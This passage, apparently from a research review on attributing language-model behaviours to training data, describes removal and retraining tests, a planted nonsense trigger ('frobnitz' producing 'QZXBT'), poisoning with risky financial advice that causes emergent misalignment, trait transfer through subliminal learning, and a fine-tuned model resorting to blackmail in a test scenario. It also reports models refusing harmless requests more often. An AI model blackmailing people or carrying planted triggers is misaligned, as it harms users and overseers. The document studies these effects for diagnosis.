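Tracking later updates clearly helped, but modelling the change in the data added almost nothing. However, two rounds give feedback little time to build up. Liu and colleagues prove that the extra term stays relatively small if the learning rate shrinks fast enough, but leave open when it might dominate. Their calculation stops at the end of a run, so it would not cover rollouts that developers save and use to train another model, as OpenAI did.

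An effect can change direction even without strong feedback. In a simulated moon landing, some records that steadied the lander looked harmful within their own round but improved the model several rounds later. Filtering one round at a time would have removed them. Liu and colleagues instead chose records by their effect over up to five rounds. Training then needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than ordinary PPO to reach the same performance, and it did better than Hu and colleagues' filtering method on every task.

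### A test with a planted cause

A method that speeds up training may still fail to find the rollouts responsible for a particular behaviour. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tests this ability with BehaviorTrace, a set of experiments in which the cause is known. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to respond to "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", both nonsense words. Ten fine-tuning examples introduced the link. GRPO then strengthened it, with a large bonus in the first 200 of 1,000 steps for some of the rollouts that contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should pick out the rollouts that received the bonus.

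In an earlier, very similar set-up, Nautiyal confirmed that such rollouts caused the behaviour. Retraining without them lowered the response rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing the same number of random rollouts did not change it.

In the main experiment, Nautiyal first gave all the rollouts in a training step the same score, based on that step's gradient. If R rollouts had received the bonus, precision was the share of those rollouts that ranked in the top R. One control ignored the behaviour and ranked steps by gradient size.

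| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size only | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Every method scored well above chance, but the control reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the targeted methods on two of the three seeds. GRPO's advantage calculation explains this. If all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient. The planted bonus made rewards unequal, so the steps that contained it had larger gradients. Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, no method did much better than chance. A score shared by all the rollouts in a step also can't distinguish between them.

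Nautiyal therefore scored rollouts separately, generating new ones from a saved checkpoint because the logs didn't include the original text. The task was to rank rollouts with "QZXBT" above others in the same group. Fluency was another confounder. By this point, 82% to 93% of responses contained the word, so the model gave low probability to responses without it. Ranking rollouts by their average log-probability, a measure of fluency, did at least as well as every gradient method in the same comparison.

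Adjusted for fluency, the areas under the curve for the three seeds were 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 for the gradient's direction, and 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737 for its size. Chance is 0.5, so size was informative on the first seed, direction on the second, and both on the third. Drawing new rollouts from the second seed's checkpoint lowered the area for direction from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. A confidence interval from one set of rollouts would not have shown this instability. The planted behaviour also varied, appearing on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts under identical settings.

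This is a small study of one model and one artificial word, and the effect of gradient size may be specific to algorithms that normalise rewards as GRPO does. But the controls take little extra work. Anyone who claims to have traced a behaviour to particular rollouts can check whether gradient size or fluency would give the same ranking, and whether the result holds for new seeds and new rollouts.

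Across the seeds, the gradient from the "QZXBT" tokens alone consistently showed partial alignment with the gradient for producing the word where it occurred naturally in responses, with cosines between 0.11 and 0.30. When the target instead had the word artificially placed at the start of a reply, the cosines were near zero or negative. As in the benchmark of invented facts, averaging over a long response seems to hide the few tokens that matter. Nautiyal suggests scoring short passages instead of whole rollouts, although this may not work for behaviours such as sycophancy, which can span an entire response.

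## Testing an attribution by changing the data and retraining

Every attribution method produces a list of documents, preference pairs or rollouts, which implies that changing them would change the model's behaviour. To test this prediction, a developer has to change the data and retrain the model.

### The removal test

The usual test removes data, in six steps:

1. Fix the prediction. Write down the prompts, the behaviour measure, the data to remove, and the expected direction and size of the effect.
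2. Remove the top-ranked data, for example the top 10%, from one copy of the training set.
3. Remove an equally large random selection from another copy.
4. Retrain on both copies and on the full data, with several seeds, drawing a new random selection for each seed.
5. Measure some unrelated behaviours in all the models.
6. Add the top-ranked data to a training set that doesn't produce the behaviour, and train again.

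Removing data has side effects whatever the data contain. The model either trains for fewer updates or, if the developer keeps the number of updates the same, sees the remaining examples more often. A random removal of the same size has the same side effects. For a behaviour that the data should have strengthened, the ranking's contribution is therefore

average rate after random removal − average rate after targeted removal

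The random selection should contain about as much text as the targeted one. If a method favours long documents, removing the same number of random documents would remove much less text.

The last step adds the data to a different set to test whether it can produce the behaviour alongside other data. Returning it to the set it came from would only repeat the original run. This step needs its own control, because adding the same number of random examples might have the same effect.

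| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Targeted removal weakens the behaviour more than random removal | The selected data contributed to it |
| Both weaken it equally | The amount of data matters, but the ranking found nothing special |
| Neither weakens it | The selection was wrong, other data can take its place, or the effect is too small to detect |
| Targeted removal also changes unrelated behaviours | The data had a broad effect, or the retrained model is simply worse |
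| Adding the data produces the behaviour, although removing it had no effect | The data is enough to cause the behaviour, but so is something else |

### A trial with a known cause

A negative result means little unless the method can find a cause known to be present. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), therefore began with a planted cause, mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which produce emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each attribution method, they then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model.

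| Selection method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The random control leaves little evidence that removing the data EK-FAC selected reduces misalignment more than removing random data. Removing EK-FAC's selection lowered the misalignment rate by 6.6 percentage points compared with the original model, but removing a random half of the data lowered it by 4.8. The 1.8-point difference is about one standard error for two models with 800 answers each, before accounting for variation between seeds.

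EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. It may have removed the less influential ones. Each method has only one misalignment rate, so the difference could also be partly due to the random seed.

This trial was easier than most real investigations. The risky examples made up half of the data and shared an obvious subject, and the number removed was exactly the number planted. Success here shows that the judge and the probe can find a concentrated cause, but they might miss one that makes up 1% of the data.

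### Filtering the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee next applied the same methods to seven behaviours with unknown causes, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, a liberal lean, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They started from the midtrained version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. To save computation, they fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the real fine-tuning data, and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model, whose original parameters stayed fixed.

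For most behaviours, removing the top 10% or 25% of examples ranked by each method and retraining did no better than removing random examples. Refusal was the main exception, and the probe and the judge were the best at finding the examples that caused it.

A probe also seemed to have found the source of a habit of citing ethical theories. The retrained model scored like the midtrained one on this habit, but it did so on every other behaviour too, so this round of fine-tuning had apparently gone badly. Someone who measured only the target behaviour would have counted the test as a success.

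The result for "your feelings are valid" is especially surprising. Only 50 of the examples, about 0.2%, combine "valid" with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 2,500 examples chosen by any of the methods did not make the model use the phrase less. Deleting those 50 using a word search would be a useful further test, because it wouldn't depend on how well a method ranks the examples.

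Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from the fine-tuning data and retrained the model, which still used bold in just as many of its answers. The model must therefore have learned to use bold before fine-tuning.

They also fine-tuned the midtrained model on only coding problems or only reasoning problems. All the behaviours except refusal appeared, although bold formatting and validating feelings were less pronounced. The model began to refuse when they mixed the coding problems with the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked in the top 25% for refusal. Refusal therefore passed both halves of the test. Adding an equal number of random conversations instead would show whether refusal depended on these particular examples or any ordinary chat data would have been enough.

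### Taught or brought out?

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations for the failures. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through weak signals spread over all the data, or the model may already have learned them in midtraining as part of an assistant character that almost any fine-tuning data would bring out.

The bold experiment and the presence of an earlier set of assistant conversations in OLMo 3's midtraining data both favour the second explanation. In another test, the midtrained model had to begin its reasoning with "Okay", as it often does anyway. Without any fine-tuning, this moved its behaviour towards the fine-tuned model's. It closed the whole gap for some behaviours but didn't increase refusal at all.

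Rosser and Lee cut off the released fine-tuned model's responses just before a behaviour appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. The midtrained model usually produced the behaviour too, except for refusal and validating feelings. They conclude that fine-tuning taught these two, yet filtering worked only for refusal. When they repeated the filtering experiment on the model from before midtraining, filtering had somewhat more effect on validating feelings, which suggests that midtraining was part of the reason filtering had failed.

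The experiment's small scale limits what it can show about the full model. By Rosser and Lee's measure, the midtrained model gave a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time, their fine-tuned version 49% and the released model 98%. Some of the differences they were trying to explain may therefore come from whether the model answered the question at all. Full fine-tuning might also teach habits that a small adapter trained on 1% of the data did not learn. But the full dataset would contain about a hundred times as many examples of each kind, so a filter that missed the same proportion would leave far more of them in.

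The tests could also have missed moderate effects. Each behaviour had 100 questions. If each answer either showed the behaviour or didn't, and about half did, the difference between two independent sets of answers would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points from sampling alone. Using the same questions for every model reduces this error, but variation between seeds would add to it, and Rosser and Lee don't say how many seeds they used.

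Filtering OLMo 2's preference data did greatly reduce harmful responses to requests with formatting instructions. That behaviour was narrow and came largely from mislabelled pairs, whereas a liberal lean or a habit of presenting both sides could come from almost any conversation.

### Influential examples as places to intervene

A removal test can fail because the method chose the wrong examples or because deleting them was too weak a change. Luo and colleagues could separate these possibilities in their experiments on unanswerable questions. Rewriting influential examples moved the behaviour in either direction, while deleting them or doubling their weight did little. The researchers used the same selection of examples for every change, retrained from the same base model with the same data order, and also applied each change to random examples.

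The experiment used two groups of training examples, those that an influence function predicted would strengthen the behaviour and those it predicted would weaken it. Deleting the second group or doubling the weight of the first should have made the models decline more often, but neither did so reliably. Trying other weights didn't reveal a steady relationship between weight and behaviour.

The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 originally declined 35% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting random training examples as refusals to answer raised this to 39%. Rewriting the examples that the influence function scored as strengthening the behaviour raised it to 43%, and rewriting those scored as weakening it raised it to 49%. The examples selected by the influence function therefore mattered more than random ones, but only when their content changed.

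This doesn't show that the original responses caused the behaviour. If z is the original example and z′ the rewritten one, the effect of rewriting is the sum of two parts:

Y(D with z′ in place of z) − Y(D) = [Y(D without z) − Y(D)] + [Y(D with z′ in place of z) − Y(D without z)]

The first bracket is the effect of removing the original text, and the second is the effect of adding the new text. If deletion has almost no effect, nearly all the effect of rewriting comes from the new text. The experiment shows that a new response to these prompts changes the model's behaviour more than a new response to a random prompt.

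Luo and colleagues used a probe to select the examples that the model represented most strongly as unanswerable. Rewriting the responses to encourage answering had a large effect, but rewriting them to decline had little, probably because many of them already declined. The effect of rewriting an example therefore depends on how much the response changes, as well as on the prompt.

The advantage over random examples was less consistent when Luo and colleagues tested refusal of harmful requests. On one set of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had a safety score of 0.79. Rewriting responses to discourage refusal lowered the score to 0.33 for one influential group, 0.47 for the other and 0.35 for random examples. On a different benchmark, the influential groups had more effect than random ones. When the rewriting encouraged refusal, the model also refused more harmless requests,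 a side effect that the safety score alone would not have revealed. Its score on a test for unnecessary refusals fell from 0.52 to as low as 0.25.

Someone who wants to fix a model may only need to know which changes to the training data would change its behaviour. An investigator who has to explain where the behaviour came from, for example to decide who was responsible for it, needs evidence about the text the model was originally trained on.

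### Diffuse causes

A diffuse cause is spread over so much of the data that removing any small part leaves the behaviour in place. Suppose that a model's refusal rate depends on the number n of relevant documents according to

refusal rate = 20% × (1 − e^(−n/100))

With 1,000 relevant documents, the rate is almost exactly 20%.

| Relevant documents removed | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| 25% | 20.0% |
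| 80% | 17.3% |
| 95% | 7.9% |

An attribution method could correctly identify 800 of the 1,000 relevant documents and still appear to fail the removal test. The developer could remove several different amounts of the relevant data, up to nearly all of it, to see how the behaviour changes with the amount removed. The developer could also start with none of the relevant documents and add them gradually, because each one has a larger effect when there are few others.

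The most systematic evidence of this kind of redundancy comes from image generators. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. To avoid retraining for every image removed, they built ensembles of separately trained models and averaged their predictions. They assigned each training image to a different combination of models. Switching off the models trained on an image removes all of its influence, while every other image remains in the training data of at least one remaining model. Twenty models, with each image assigned to ten, would give 184,756 combinations.

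Dai and Gifford generated a picture, then repeatedly regenerated it from the same noise, leaving out a different training image each time. They call the largest resulting change the counterfactual radius. Across 24 ensembles, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius shrank as the training set grew. It also shrank with training set size when they removed all the photographs of one person or all the works of one artist. In an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, one generated picture most resembled a landscape by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones, but removing all of his paintings left the picture largely unchanged.

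Switching off models could itself have affected these results, so Dai and Gifford repeated the test by training 1,282 separate models on sets of 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time. They again found smaller changes with the larger set. This could also be because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset, so they divided the digits into 96 groups and removed a whole group at a time, which kept the removed share constant. The changes were still smaller with the larger set.

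Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing a picture to a single training image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's image generators. This extrapolates well beyond the dataset sizes they tested, since commercial models train on up to about a billion images. They also note that even these models occasionally copy a training image. Still, the direction of the trend is clear, and they plausibly suggest that it occurs because large datasets contain the same useful features many times.

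Dai draws a broader conclusion in WebWire's *When AI art has no author* (2026), a press release about the study. He argues that if removing each piece of data in turn leaves the output unchanged, it makes little sense to attribute the output to any one piece. This is reasonable for single pieces, but the output may still have a cause in the data, since redundant sources can be responsible together. The paper doesn't go as far as Dai and leaves open the possibility of attributing a picture to larger groups of data.

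### Traits inherited from a teacher

Language models can acquire a diffuse trait from another model's writing. Anthropic describes this effect, called subliminal learning, on its Alignment Science blog. A "teacher" model that prefers owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on the numbers comes to prefer owls too. Searching the data for mentions of owls would find nothing. The effect occurs only if the teacher and student have the same base model.

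A cause that is spread throughout the data can still have a compact effect inside the model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning in two open models works through a single steering vector added to the model's activations. When no set of documents stands out, looking for such a change in the model may therefore be more productive than ranking the documents again.

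Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes traits that pass between models with different starting points, so subliminal learning can't fully explain them. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data and varied which models wrote the responses. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in an artificial test scenario. These traits did not persist when the researchers used the responses from the OLMo data, which other companies' models had written.

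To find out which responses mattered for the confusion about dates, the researchers split the 10,000 prompts into the 734 where either response mentioned a date and the other 9,266. They then changed the responses in each group separately.

| Responses to the date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Confusion about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
| OLMo data | Gemini | No |
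| Prompts removed | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |
| Gemini | OLMo data | Yes |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that involved role-play. The researchers describe the date prompts as both sufficient and necessary for the confusion. The last row of the table shows that Gemini's responses to these prompts are sufficient. But the responses are necessary only when other responses to the same prompts would replace them, because the confusion survives when the prompts are removed.

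Replacing the responses to the date prompts gives the student different guidance about dates, while deleting the prompts leaves it with no direct guidance, so it presumably generalises from Gemini's other responses. The researchers don't know whether the student infers a whole character from those responses or learns from milder examples of the same habit that the filter missed.

Blackmail seemed to have many sufficient causes. Using Gemini's responses on just 89 prompts, mostly harmful requests that one of the models had refused, was enough to increase it. A third trait, expressing distress when a user keeps saying that the answer is wrong, depended little on the teacher but became weaker when the prompts changed. These results are preliminary, but they show why an investigator should vary prompts and responses separately. For blackmail and confusion about dates, the developers could identify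 the choice of teacher as a training factor and change it, even though they couldn't name the responsible documents.

### When attribution methods disagree

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers may accept a ranking without it if a second method gives a similar one. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, scoring 1,000 random training documents for each. The methods use gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's numerical representation of the text, or shared words.

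Methods usually organised the documents similarly if they used the same kind of information, but agreed little if they used different kinds. Rankings based on gradients, for example, had a negligible correlation with rankings based on text representations. The pattern was similar across models from three families, so the disagreement comes mainly from the methods rather than noise.

Even among gradient-based methods, agreement depends on how it is measured. Rankings by gradient similarity and by an influence function had almost no correlation on average, yet one ranking often predicted which of two documents the other would place higher. The prediction used a weight fitted separately for each query. This weight could be negative, so two methods that ranked the documents in exactly opposite orders would predict each other perfectly. If the methods gave the same order for some queries and the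 reverse for others, the predictions could be good while the average correlation was near zero. In that case, an investigator who needs to know whether a document strengthened or weakened a behaviour could not substitute one method for the other.

Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain any models without the selected documents, so their results can't show which ranking is right. If two rankings disagree, one method may be wrong, or the two may measure different effects. Agreement between two gradient methods is weak evidence that they are right, because they can share a mistake, such as favouring short texts. To settle a disagreement, a developer can retrain the model three times, leaving out the documents only the first method selected, then those only the second selected, then a random set, and compare the results.

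In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) retrained a model on a problem small enough to control fully. The model learns to make predictions from tables by training on 5,000 artificial tasks. They knew how they had generated every task, including whether it contained a shortcut, a misleading pattern that happens to predict the answer. Each time they removed training data, they retrained the model from scratch with the same number of updates.

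Removing the 5% of tasks that an influence function ranked highest lowered the model's average area under the curve on 22 real datasets by 0.013. Random removal lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four runs, and removing the lowest-ranked tasks raised it by 0.003. A good ranking would produce results in this order. But if the 0.013 drop came from a single run, then with only four random-removal runs to compare it to, a gap this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

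Bouadi and colleagues also compared how well the methods found tasks with shortcuts when the behaviour to be explained was the model's performance on data with misleading patterns. The next table shows how over-represented these tasks were in each method's top 5%, and how much more the score fell after removing the highest-ranked shortcut tasks than after removing random shortcut tasks.

| Method | Over-representation of shortcut tasks | Extra fall in score |
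|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1.60 times | 0.030 |
| TracIn | 1.81 times | 0.023 |
| TRAK | 1.10 times | 0.008 |
| Similarity of internal states | 1.00 times | −0.002 |

TracIn was the best at finding tasks with the expected label, but the influence function was better at finding tasks whose removal mattered. The difference between the two methods was small, and results for other kinds of task were mixed. Still, the result is a reason not to judge an attribution by whether the top documents look right.

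Individual rankings also varied between repeated estimates, with an average correlation of 0.85 for the influence function. The correlation rose to 0.91 when Bouadi and colleagues summed the scores for each way of generating a task. If two runs select different documents from the same source, removing the whole source is probably a better test than removing individual documents.

### Wording the finding

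Suppose a model refuses 20% of medical questions, and a developer has tested 2,000 fine-tuning examples that an attribution method identified as the cause. The developer's report should state what they changed, the result of the control and the training set-up. The table shows suitable wording for four possible findings.

| Finding | Wording |
|---|---|
| Confirmed cause | "Removing these 2,000 examples lowered the refusal rate from 20% to 3%, while removing random examples left it at 19%. Adding them to a dataset without refusals raised its rate from 1% to 15%." |
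| Partial cause | "Removing these examples lowered the rate to 13%, compared with 19% for random examples. Something else in the training keeps it at 13%." |
| Diffuse cause | "Removing up to 25% of the data had no more effect when a method chose the examples than when chance did. Using a different teacher for all the responses lowered the rate to 4%." |
| Undetected cause | "Removing these examples lowered the rate by 1 point more than removing random ones (95% interval −4 to 6 points)." |

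Retraining can confirm a cause only for the training recipe tested. A model with different pretraining might refuse even without these examples, and a later stage of training might cancel their effect.

In the partial case, removing the examples lowered the refusal rate from 19% in the control to 13%. The developer still can't attribute about 30% of refusals to those examples, because the effects of removing different groups separately may not sum to the effect of removing them together.

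Calling a cause diffuse requires positive evidence, such as showing that a change to the whole dataset removes the behaviour, or that models trained on very different parts of the data all show it. Failing to find a small set of responsible examples is not enough, because the method may have missed them. If the behaviour also appears without the suspected stage of training, as bold formatting apparently did in OLMo 3, the developer should look at an earlier stage before calling the cause diffuse.

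A report that no effect was detected should always include the interval for the effect. The interval in the table makes a 10-point effect unlikely but is compatible with a 5-point effect.
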